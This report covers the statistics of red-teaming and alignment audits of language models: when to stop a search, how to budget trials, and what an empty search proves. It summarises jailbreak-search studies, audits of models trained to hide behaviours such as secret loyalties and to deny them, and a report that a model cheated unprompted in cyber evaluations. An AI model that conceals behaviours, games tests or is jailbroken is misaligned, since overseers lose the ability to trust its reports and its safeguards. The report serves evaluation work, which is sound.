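# When to stop red-teaming: setting search and audit budgets when there may be nothing to find

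## What is being searched for, and why might it not be there?

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws before malicious attackers do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it, in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Today much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. AI companies, government institutes and outside research groups carry it out.

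In alignment auditing, which is closely related to red-teaming, an auditor investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as a concealed political loyalty. These behaviours may affect users even when nobody is attacking the model.

Unlike a crew searching for a sunken ship, red-teamers and auditors don't know whether what they are looking for exists. If they find nothing in a week, it could mean that they should search harder or that they should have stopped days earlier. In this report, *target* means any flaw, behaviour or attack that a search is meant to find.

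### A jailbreak and a hidden behaviour

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards a developer built around a model. Many jailbreaks work once, on one request. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key", meaning one technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

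In July 2026, FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in four leading models. It tested each model with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a stock of known components, and 500 that experts assembled from the same stock (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*, technical report). The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random attacks nor the expert ones included any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, the team could report only that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

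The clearest example of a search for hidden behaviours comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models built for practising audits. Each model was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to admit to it when asked. The auditor, an AI agent, questions the model until the auditor has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Flattery turns up in ordinary replies, but a secret loyalty may surface only in certain contexts, and an auditor that never raises the right subject will see nothing unusual.

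Researchers planted something to find in every AuditBench model, but an auditor examining a newly trained commercial model can't be sure there is anything to find.

### Existence, frequency and effort

The question "Is this model safe from X?" can mean at least three things, and people often test for one and report the result as an answer to another.

Red-teaming can be used to find out whether a flaw exists. One reproducible success is enough to show that it does, however contrived the method. Adversarial trials suit this purpose because testers can look wherever they think the flaw is and change approach when something partly works, without needing a representative sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. Failing to find a flaw is much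 less conclusive, since it may be somewhere the testers didn't look.

The question can also be how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Answering it requires a sample of inputs that resemble those real users send, and a count of every outcome, including runs where the behaviour didn't appear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this resemblance as one of three conditions for any claim about deployed behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has produced similar counts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated without being prompted to in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) of AISI's cyber evaluations. Whether that rate would hold in an office depends on how closely the office's tasks resemble those evaluations.

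Adversarial search gives badly wrong estimates of how often a model fails, and Chouldechova and colleagues show why. Earlier researchers had put 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, once each and with no jailbreak, and scored 31% as successes. Chouldechova's team put the same requests to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 replies succeeded. By that measure, 83% were successes. The judging systems weren't identical, so the gap is approximate, but most of it plausibly comes from the repeated attempts. Papers use "attack success rate" both for the chance of success on a typical try and for the chance of at least one success in 50 tries, although these are different quantities.

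The remaining meaning concerns how much effort an attacker would need to find it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, the other on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, both score 100%, although one took ten times the effort. Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to breach a system. Measuring it also requires adversarial trials, but with a running record of the hours or dollars spent, and with testers whose skills and tools resemble those of the attacker in question.

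Asking only whether a system has vulnerabilities can miss large improvements in how hard it is to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described an increase of about that size, from ten minutes to seven hours.

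### Exists where, and by whose standard?

AISI's record raises an objection to the whole premise. If skilled testers find a universal jailbreak every time, why plan for its absence?

"Universal jailbreak" has no single definition, so a technique could easily meet one standard and fail another. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of the requests in one domain. In the human red-teaming programme behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants had to find a strategy that worked across eight set queries. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as a reply from a model without safeguards. AISI refers to techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories".

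What testers find also depends on where they look. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million variants, and deliberately left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. They found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result applies only to the space they searched. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks reported to it, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. This second-hand account does not contradict FAR.AI's result, because the testers searched different spaces at different times with different methods.

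"The target exists" is best read as "something within reach of this search would count as a success by this standard". In that sense, the target may be absent even when the search is for jailbreaks. A hidden behaviour may be absent in a more literal sense, since perhaps nothing in training ever produced one. But whether a model has a hidden behaviour can also be a matter of degree. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed their planted behaviours by checking that each trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained original did.

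### The vocabulary of a search

A *trial* is one attempt to expose the target. It may be a single prompt, a conversation, an agent's whole run, or, in FAR.AI's case, one assembled attack tried on many requests. Trials vary widely in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computation three attack methods needed to succeed on half of the test requests against one version of the open model Tulu 3. The highest amount was almost 13 times the lowest.

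A *hit* is a trial that exposes the target, as scored by the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an output counts. Judges make mistakes. If α is the true chance that a trial succeeds, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected share of trials scored as successes is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

If a model doesn't have the flaw, α is zero and every hit is a false positive. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 will still produce, on average, one hit in 200 trials, so a hit needs checking before anyone acts on it.

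The *hit rate*, written q, is the chance that one trial produces a hit if the target exists. Kaur argues that q is a property of the model, search procedure, scoring rule, assumed attacker and sampling method together, so changing any of the last four changes q even if the model stays the same. FAR.AI's results on Gemini 3.1 Pro support this. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 18 (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 (46%) of the 500 attacks that experts assembled. A new method can also raise q for one target and lower it for another. When the AuditBench agent received summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

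The *prior*, π, is the probability that the target exists, judged before the search begins. It might be based on what testers found in earlier models, what is known about the model's training, or little more than an expert's hunch. AISI's record would justify a prior close to 1 for "some universal jailbreak that a skilled team can find given enough time". The prior should be much smaller for a specific hidden loyalty in an ordinary commercial model.

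The *budget*, N, is the largest number of trials, hours or dollars the search may use, and a *stopping rule* determines when the search ends. The simplest rule, first-hit stopping, ends the search at the first hit or when the budget runs out. Other rules use the results as they arrive. For example, AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

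### Why the budget comes first

If a team plans to stop red-teaming at the first hit, the search can end that way only when the model is flawed. On a sound model every trial fails, and the 5,000th looks the same as the fifth, so the search ends only at a limit someone chose in advance. Knowing whether a flaw exists would help the team set that limit, but the team is running the search to find that out.

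Kaur argues that a laboratory can calculate, before it runs any tests, what a clean result would entitle it to claim, given a rate of harm, a number of trials and a standard of evidence. A team that instead carries on while it feels suspicious and stops when the launch date gets close will struggle to say afterwards how much it can conclude from finding nothing. The stopping rule may still respond to results as they come in, but the rule and a ceiling on testing have to be set beforehand.

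Feffer and colleagues make a similar demand for practical reasons. In their red-teaming checklist, they ask organisers to decide before starting which specific vulnerability to look for, how much risk is acceptable and what counts as success. They also ask organisers to say whether there is a time limit and how much computing power is available.

### The running example

One set of numbers will recur. A team is testing a new model for one particular flaw. Experience with similar models suggests a 10% chance that the flaw is there. If it is, each trial has a 2% chance of exposing it. The team can afford 200 trials and will stop at the first hit. In symbols:

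- π = P(target exists) = 0.1
- q = P(hit on one trial, given that the target exists) = 0.02
- N = 200 trials

This setup assumes that trials are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of success on the next, and that the judge makes no errors, so a sound model never produces a hit. If K is the trial that would give the first hit, the search ends at trial K or trial 200, whichever comes first. For a sound model there is no K, so the search always runs to trial 200.

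The values are illustrative, but the hit rate is realistic, close to the 1.8% that FAR.AI's random search achieved on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before any testing, the chance that the first trial produces a hit is π × q = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one in 500. The team should therefore expect early trials to find nothing, whether or not the model is flawed.

A team can get the budget wrong by stopping too soon on a flawed model, which then goes into use with the flaw undiscovered, or by spending effort on a sound model when another model needed it. The second error is easy to overlook because any harm appears in the model that got less attention. Raising N makes the first error less likely, but it takes more effort away from other models whenever the model being searched is sound, which is nine times in ten if the prior probability of a flaw is 10%.

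A team can make both errors in the same exercise. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, kept returning to kinds of harm where they succeeded easily. They spent their effort on flaws that were already obvious, and may not have tested harder-to-probe risks at all.

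## Why does a search that stops at the first hit cost most when there is nothing to find?

First-hit stopping saves effort only on flawed models, and a few lines of algebra show how much.

Trial k takes place only if the k − 1 trials before it all failed. If the target exists, each trial fails with probability 1 − q, so trial k takes place with probability (1 − q)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities for trials 1 to N gives the expected number of trials:

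1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + ... + (1 − q)^(N−1) = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q

If the target doesn't exist, the search uses exactly N trials. Before anyone knows which case applies, the expected cost is an average of the two, weighted by the prior:

π × (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q + (1 − π) × N

In the running example, q is 0.02 and N is 200, so (1 − q)^N is about 0.018. A flawed model takes 0.982 / 0.02 ≈ 49 trials on average, and a sound model takes all 200. With a 10% prior that a model is flawed, the overall average is 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 200 ≈ 185 trials. Sound models account for 180 of those 185, or about 97%.

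A flawed model takes at most 1/q = 50 trials on average, however large the cap. Doubling the cap to 400 adds less than one trial to that average, but it adds 200 trials for a sound model. Almost all the extra trials in a more thorough search are therefore run on models that have no flaw.

A flawed model takes few trials on average only if the flaw is easy to expose. With a hit rate of 0.1% instead of 2%, it would take an average of 181 trials under the same cap of 200, and 82% of searches would find nothing.

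The prior matters just as much. Keeping the 2% hit rate and the cap of 200, the costs are:

| Prior that the flaw exists | Average trials per model | Saving compared with always running 200 | Share of trials spent on sound models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | under 1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 185 | 8% | 97% |
| 50% | 125 | 38% | 80% |
| 90% | 64 | 68% | 31% |

A judge's mistakes can make sound models seem to need fewer trials than they do. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, 63% of searches on sound models will stop at a false alarm, and the average search will fall from 200 trials to about 127. But if the team checks each false alarm and resumes the search, it will still run all 200 trials.

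### Budgeting for empty searches

Teams that hunt for jailbreaks may get used to large savings from stopping at the first hit, because the prior probability that a jailbreak exists is often close to 1. If they expected the same savings when planning an audit for hidden loyalties, they would set far too small a budget, because there may be none to find.

Suppose a team has ten models to audit, each with the 10% prior of the running example, and sets aside 49 trials for each, or 490 in all. It will usually run out of trials during the third audit. The expected total is about 1,850 trials, and there is a 36% chance that all ten searches find nothing and use the full 2,000. The team should reserve 2,000 trials and treat any left unused after an early hit as a bonus.

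The trials saved by stopping at the first flaw may be needed later. If the developer fixes the flaw, the team has to search the repaired model again, and if the fix worked, that search runs to the cap. In the running example, finding a flaw and confirming its repair would take about 49 + 200 = 249 trials, compared with 200 for a model that was sound from the start. A futility stop, which ends a search once further trials look unlikely to be worthwhile, can reduce the number of trials run on sound models, but the team will then miss some flaws that a full search would have found.

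### Protocols that run until a hit

Published red-teaming systems often work this way, with much smaller caps. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 as agents, which means they could use tools to carry out tasks. Its automated system, STING, uses language models to plan an attack, hold the conversation and judge the result. The test set has 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, which makes 176 prompts. STING tried up to ten strategies on each prompt, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and moved to the next prompt as soon as one strategy succeeded. Testing a model could therefore take between 176 and 1,760 strategies.

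Under this protocol, STING uses more strategies on models that are harder to break. In English, it succeeded on 150 of the 176 prompts against Qwen3-Next, but on only 78 against GPT-5.1. It tried all 10 strategies on each of the 98 prompts where it failed against GPT-5.1, for a total of 980. The 78 successes can't have used more than 780, so at least 56% of the strategies were spent on prompts where STING found nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, where STING succeeded on about 29% of prompts, that share was at least 71%.

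In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested a new defence against seven multi-turn attack methods. Five stop as soon as they succeed on a harmful request, while the other two always hold three conversations per request, even if the first succeeds. The cap on attempts also varies, from three per request for one method to nine for another. The team points out that these differences make the raw success rates hard to compare.

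*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, directly tests how much the cap matters by holding five methods to the same limits of three retries per turn, no restarts and ten interactions in total. The methods differed substantially in how much their success depended on the budget. An attack may therefore look better than its rivals only because its designers let it search longer.

### What one hit reveals about the hit rate

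If a team also wants to know how easily a flaw appears, stopping at the first hit gives it very little data, only how many trials it took to get that hit.

The obvious estimate of the hit rate is one divided by the number of trials up to the first hit, but it is biased upward. In the running example, it averages about 8%, four times the true rate, because a hit on the first trial gives an estimate of 100% and a hit on the second gives 50%. A typical search on a flawed model succeeds by trial 35. A hit on exactly that trial is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from about 0.07% to 10%.

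The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described a related problem with counting blood cells in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). If a scientist counts 1,000 cells, a type that makes up 20% of them is estimated at 20 ± 1.3%, which is needlessly precise for many purposes, but a type that makes up 1% is estimated at 1 ± 0.31%, which is too imprecise to rule out 2%. The scientist therefore needs a rough idea of the answer before choosing the right sample size.

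Haldane's solution was to fix the number of rare cells instead and keep counting until that many had turned up. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. If the mth hit comes on trial n, the estimate

(m − 1) / (n − 1)

is unbiased, as Haldane proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945). First-hit stopping is the case m = 1, where the formula gives zero for every hit after the first trial. (For a hit on the first trial it gives 0/0, which has to count as 100%.) The average is still correct, because a flaw with a 2% hit rate produces an estimate of 100% in 2% of searches and zero in the rest. But no individual estimate is any use.

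More hits make the estimated hit rate more precise, but slowly. For a rare target, the standard error is roughly the hit rate divided by √m, where m is the number of hits, so with a single hit the error is about as large as the rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes 100 hits, or about 5,000 trials in the running example. Barnard (1945) replied in *Economy in Sampling* that Haldane's method was one instance of a more general theory that had been in use since 1943.

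A team can stop at the first hit, which shows that a flaw exists, and then decide separately whether it is worth measuring how often the flaw occurs. If the model has no flaw, the team never has to make that second decision.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Pooling many searches makes up for the shortage of hits, but if the team then reports the average number of queries per successful attack, it leaves out every run that reached the cap without a hit. Statisticians call such runs *censored* because the first hit, if there is one, lies beyond the cap.

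The average length of successful searches leaves out sound models, and a cap on trials lowers it for flawed ones. In the running example, a hit on a flawed model takes 50 trials on average without a cap. With a cap of 200, the successful searches average 46 trials. With a cap of 50 they average 21, and with a cap of 20 they average 10. A team that cut its budget would therefore see its attacks appear to get faster.

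Miah and colleagues found that their defence raised the average number of attempts per harmful request from 3.4 to 9.2. They ran an automated single-prompt attack against the small open model Qwen3-8B, with up to ten attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of requests without the defence and 16.7% with it. The 9.2 average must include failures, counted as ten attempts each, because more than a third of the successes against the defence came within three attempts.

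Excluding the failures gives an average of about 3 attempts per success without the defence and about 5 with it, which makes the defence look modest. For their multi-turn tests, Miah and colleagues use a better measure, which divides the average effort per request, including failures, by the success rate. Applying that measure here gives about 3.5 attempts per success without the defence and 55 with it, roughly a 15-fold increase.

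If every target exists and has the same hit rate q, the average number of trials per success is 1/q whatever the cap. For the flawed models in the running example, that is 50 trials at any budget. The average rises steeply once the pool includes sound models. The team then runs about 185 trials per model and finds a flaw in 9.8% of models, so it runs about 1,880 trials for each flaw it finds.

The measure is weak because it depends on the number of successes, which may be tiny. Miah and colleagues report that their defence multiplied the cost of one attack method, ICON, by 122. That figure is based on two successes in 120 requests. A third success would have lowered it to about 80, and with none they could not have calculated it.

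### Discovery curves and hazards

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The researchers can't leave those patients out, but don't know how long they will live. Survival analysis uses the fact that each of these patients lived at least until the study ended. Talokar and colleagues apply it to red-teaming, with the number of strategies tried in place of time.

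Their *discovery curve* gives the share of prompts on which an attack has succeeded within the first *s* strategies. They estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics. At each step, the method calculates the fraction of prompts still unbroken and still under test that survive the next strategy. Multiplying these fractions gives the share still unbroken, and the discovery curve is one minus that share.

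If every run has the same cap, as in the experiment, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the running percentage of prompts broken. The method matters when caps differ. In a hypothetical set of 20 prompts, half have a cap of five strategies and half have a cap of ten. Eight break within the first five strategies, four in each group. Of the six that continue, three break by the tenth. A simple count gives 11 out of 20, or 55%, but six of the unbroken prompts were never tested on the last five strategies. Kaplan–Meier multiplies the share that survived the first five strategies (12/20) by the share of continuing prompts that survived the next five (3/6). This gives a survival share of 30%, so the estimated discovery rate at ten strategies is 70%.

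That correction assumes that the prompts with the shorter cap would have gone on to break at the same rate as the others. It fails if testers give up sooner on prompts that look hopeless, for reasons that don't appear in the data.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) examines how to predict the number of replies a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. If researchers draw the cut-offs for ending each run at random, without regard to the prompt, few runs on the safest prompts last long enough to check a prediction of a long wait, and the resulting guarantees become unreliable. The paper proposes setting a different cut-off for each prompt.

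The *hazard* is the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. It stays the same for a single flaw with a constant hit rate, but it falls for a mixture of flawed and sound models, because flawed models drop out of the search once the team finds their flaws. In the running example, it starts at one in 500, falls to about one in 3,400 by the 100th trial, and is about one in 25,000 by the 200th. A team should therefore expect its discovery curve to flatten even if no individual flaw gets harder to find.

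Talokar and colleagues used hazards to compare seven languages on three of the models, comparing each language with English on the same harmful task so that hard tasks wouldn't distort the result. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had a hazard between 1.18 and 2.08 times that in English. On Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times that in English. The team attributes this largely to the model using tools poorly in Telugu, so it may have failed at the harmful task without being any more cautious. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences.

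The same experiment shows why a censored run should not be treated as a safe one. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded for 78 of the 176 prompts in English, but for 136 in at least one of the seven languages. So most of the 98 searches that found nothing after ten English strategies had missed something, because 58 of those prompts led to a successful attack in another language. Switching languages changes the search as well as lengthening it, so this result doesn't show what another 60 strategies in English would have found.

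### Scores that take effort into account

People comparing models often want a single number instead of a whole discovery curve. The ordinary mean time to the first hit is infinite if any model is sound, so survival analysts use a *restricted mean*, which counts any wait longer than the limit as equal to the limit. The expected number of trials in a capped search is a restricted mean, because each empty run counts as 200 trials.

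Talokar and colleagues turn the idea round, so that a higher number means a weaker model. Their Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD, is the sum of the discovery curve's values at every strategy up to the cap:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + ... + Dis(S)

Here Dis(s) is the share of prompts broken within the first s strategies, and S is the maximum number tried per prompt. Suppose two models are each broken on half of all prompts within ten strategies. If the weaker model is always broken at the first strategy, its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the stronger model is broken only at the tenth, its RMJD is 0.5, although the attack success rate is 50% for both. The average number of strategies used per prompt is S − RMJD + Dis(S), which is 5.5 for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger.

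In the experiment, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to misuse by RMJD, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simpler score, for how much of each harmful task the model carried out, gave a similar order, so here RMJD mostly confirmed that ranking. Cutting the cap from ten strategies to five lowered the simpler score by only 9.4%, while the higher cap meant trying five more strategies on every prompt where none worked.

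Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, take another approach and reduce the credit for slow successes. Their concern is detection, since every extra query to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (extra queries used / extra queries allowed)²

where "extra" means after the first. Even the slowest possible success scores 0.8. Averaging over all requests gives the final figure.

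Menon and Cheng tested the discounted success rate on three small open models with 100 harmful requests. Discounting lowered the success rate of the attack method GCG against Vicuna from 54% to 45%, with a budget of 250 iterations. It lowered PAIR's rate against Zephyr from 60% to 48%, with a budget of 20. But PAIR's discounted score is exactly four fifths of its success rate on all three models, so every success must have received the maximum discount. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments, so its discounted scores contain no information about when it first succeeded.

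The formula also scores a success higher when the cap is larger. A success after ten extra queries loses 0.05 if the cap is 20, but only 0.0005 if the cap is 200. Every failure scores zero, so an attack that stops after one failed query scores the same as one that fails after hundreds.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A succeeds on 45% of requests, always on the first trial, and attack B succeeds on 60%, always on the 20th and last:

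| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 45% | 60% |
| Step-discounted success rate | 45% | 48% |
| Trials per success, failures included | 25 | 33 |
| RMJD with a cap of 20 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

B does better on the step-discounted score, although A needs fewer trials per success. Cost per success and RMJD are better for planning a budget because both include the resources spent on failures.

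When every trial against a model fails, its RMJD and step-discounted score are both zero, whether there were 20 trials or 2,000, and its cost per success is undefined. A report of an empty search therefore also needs to state the number of trials.

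## What does an empty search show?

When a team reports that n trials found nothing, anyone can work out how common the flaw could still be. With a hit rate of q, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. A flaw with a high hit rate would almost certainly have turned up, so the team can rule out high rates. Suppose it rules out every rate at which an empty search would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

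(1 − q)^n = 0.05

If α now stands for that 5%, or for whatever cut-off the team prefers, the answer is

highest remaining hit rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 200 empty trials this is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%. Statisticians call it a 95% upper confidence bound.

When n is large, the 95% bound after n empty trials is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 200 trials it gives 1.5%. With very few trials it is too high. After 10 empty trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

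| Hit rate to rule out | Empty trials needed at 95% confidence | Empty trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The last row matters for widely used systems. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would fail about ten times a day.

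Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, used the bound to price insurance against software failure. They credit the formula to Dick Hamlet, whose *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985) set out how many tests a program must pass before we can consider it correct with a given probability. If a failure would cost $1 million and the program has passed a million random tests, the 95% bound is about three in a million, so the insurer charges about $3 per run before profit, or about $3,000 a day for a program that runs a thousand times a day. The price is pessimistic because it treats the highest plausible failure rate as the actual one.

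The "95%" describes the test, not the particular model. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that it means software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. A team that searches for 20 separate flaws, each with a hit rate of exactly 1.49%, should expect one of the searches to find nothing.

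### The probability that the flaw exists

However many trials come up empty, the bound never reaches zero, so it can't settle whether the flaw exists. For that, the team needs its prior. A sound model always produces an empty search, while a flawed one does so with probability (1 − q)^n. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − q)^n

where the odds are the probability that the flaw exists divided by the probability that it doesn't.

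In the running example, the prior odds of a flaw are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Two hundred empty trials multiply those odds by (0.98)^200, or 0.0176, which lowers them to 0.00195 and the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.2%. About every 34 empty trials halve the odds, so most of the drop comes early. The probability reaches 5% after 37 empty trials and 1% after 119.

Counting cases makes the formula easier to trust. Of 10,000 models like this one, 1,000 have the flaw and 9,000 don't. The search misses the flaw in about 18 of the 1,000, so it finds nothing in about 9,018 models, and about 18 of those have the flaw.

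In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) derived the same formula for the probability that a program is fault-free after passing a series of tests. They also showed that a confidence level can badly mislead anyone who reads it as a probability. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing all the tests, so about 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 fault-free ones. A program that passes therefore has a 29% chance of being fault-free, although the usual calculation gives 95% confidence. They add that a program by "notorious incompetents" would get the same confidence level as one by the best company in the field if both passed the same tests.

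AISI's record supports a very high prior that a universal jailbreak exists. With a prior of 99% and the same 2% hit rate, 200 empty trials still leave a 64% chance that there is one.

### When the hit rate is a guess

The fall from 10% to 0.2% depends on knowing that a flaw, if there is one, would show up in 2% of trials. A team searching for a flaw it has never seen doesn't know this rate. It might estimate an average of 2% while accepting that some flaws would appear in one in 10 trials and others in fewer than one in 10,000.

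A beta distribution is a standard way to express this kind of uncertainty. Beta(a, b) spreads probability over rates between 0 and 1, with a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(0.2, 9.8) has a mean of 2% but is very lopsided, with half its probability below about one in 450 and 27% below one in 10,000. The mean is still 2% because there is a 5% chance that the hit rate is above one in ten.

To find the chance of missing an existing flaw, the team has to average (1 − q)^n over all these possible rates. For a beta distribution, the average is a simple product:

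P(n empty trials, given that the target exists) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a trial fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The first is 9.8/10, or 98%, as in the original example. The factors rise to 208.8/209, or 99.9%, by the 200th trial, because each failure makes it more likely that the flaw, if it exists, is hard to expose. The product of all 200 factors is 0.54.

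| Empty trials | Miss chance, hit rate fixed at 2% | Probability of a flaw | Miss chance, hit rate from Beta(0.2, 9.8) | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 3.9% | 69% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 54% | 5.6% |
| 2,000 | near 0 | near 0 | 34% | 3.7% |
| 20,000 | near 0 | near 0 | 22% | 2.3% |

So the same search, with the same average hit rate, leaves the probability of a flaw at either 0.2% or 5.6%. In the uncertain case, more trials help very slowly, and cutting the chance of missing a flaw to 5% would take about 30 million trials.

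Beta(0.2, 9.8) is a pessimistic choice. With Beta(2, 98), which has the same mean but much less spread, 200 trials miss an existing flaw 11% of the time, and finding nothing leaves a 1.2% chance that the flaw exists. Still, conventional software gives some reason to expect a wide spread. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

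Flaws that escape a long search are mostly the ones that are hard to find. Under a Beta(0.2, 9.8) prior, a flaw that has survived 200 trials has an average hit rate of about one in 1,050. That rate is somewhat reassuring if the concern is how often ordinary users will trigger the flaw, but much less so if one success would be a disaster or if an attacker might have a better method than the testers did. Voas and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which the estimated risk falls as tests keep passing, but so does the chance that more testing will expose any remaining faults.

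### Near-duplicate trials

Suppose the team's 200 prompts are 20 ideas, each reworded ten times, and the ten versions of an idea always succeed or fail together. The team has run only 20 independent trials. It would have a 67% chance of missing a flaw with a 2% hit rate, and finding nothing would lower the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 6.9%.

Usually the overlap is partial. Salako and Zhao represent it with a model that the statistician Klotz proposed in 1973, which adds one number, λ, the chance that a hit is followed immediately by another hit. In the notation used here, the probability of an empty search is

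(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q))^(n − 1)

If λ equals q, a hit has no effect on the next trial and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. If λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − q, because every trial repeats the first result and 200 trials provide no more evidence than one. In the running example, a λ of 0.5 raises the miss chance from 1.8% to 13% and leaves a 1.4% chance that a flaw exists. A λ of 0.9 raises the miss chance to 65%, about the same as with the ten-fold rewording.

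An empty search can't show whether hits would cluster, because it contains none. Salako and Zhao therefore ask the assessor to say in advance how likely dependence is, and then take the most pessimistic result consistent with that answer. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects at all that the tests are positively correlated, successful tests raise confidence at first but eventually lower it. This is because a very long run of successes gives the assessor reason to suspect that the tests are too easy, or that whatever checks the results is missing failures.

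If the system may have no faults at all, however, confidence keeps rising, but only towards a ceiling. With a 90% prior that the system is fault-free and a 5% prior that the tests are positively correlated, Salako and Zhao's formula puts the ceiling at about 95%. Adding more tests of the same kind can't raise confidence past it, because a fault-free system and a faulty one facing endlessly repeated tests would produce the same record.

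### Changed models and different inputs

The trials also have to be on the same model. If a team runs 150 on one version and 50 on the version it intends to release, it can't simply add them. If the update made the earlier trials irrelevant, the 50 would leave a 3.9% chance of a flaw in the running example, compared with 0.2% after 200 trials on the final version. In the strict practice Bertolino and Strigini describe for critical software, developers restart testing after every change and release the program only after a series of tests since the last change has found nothing.

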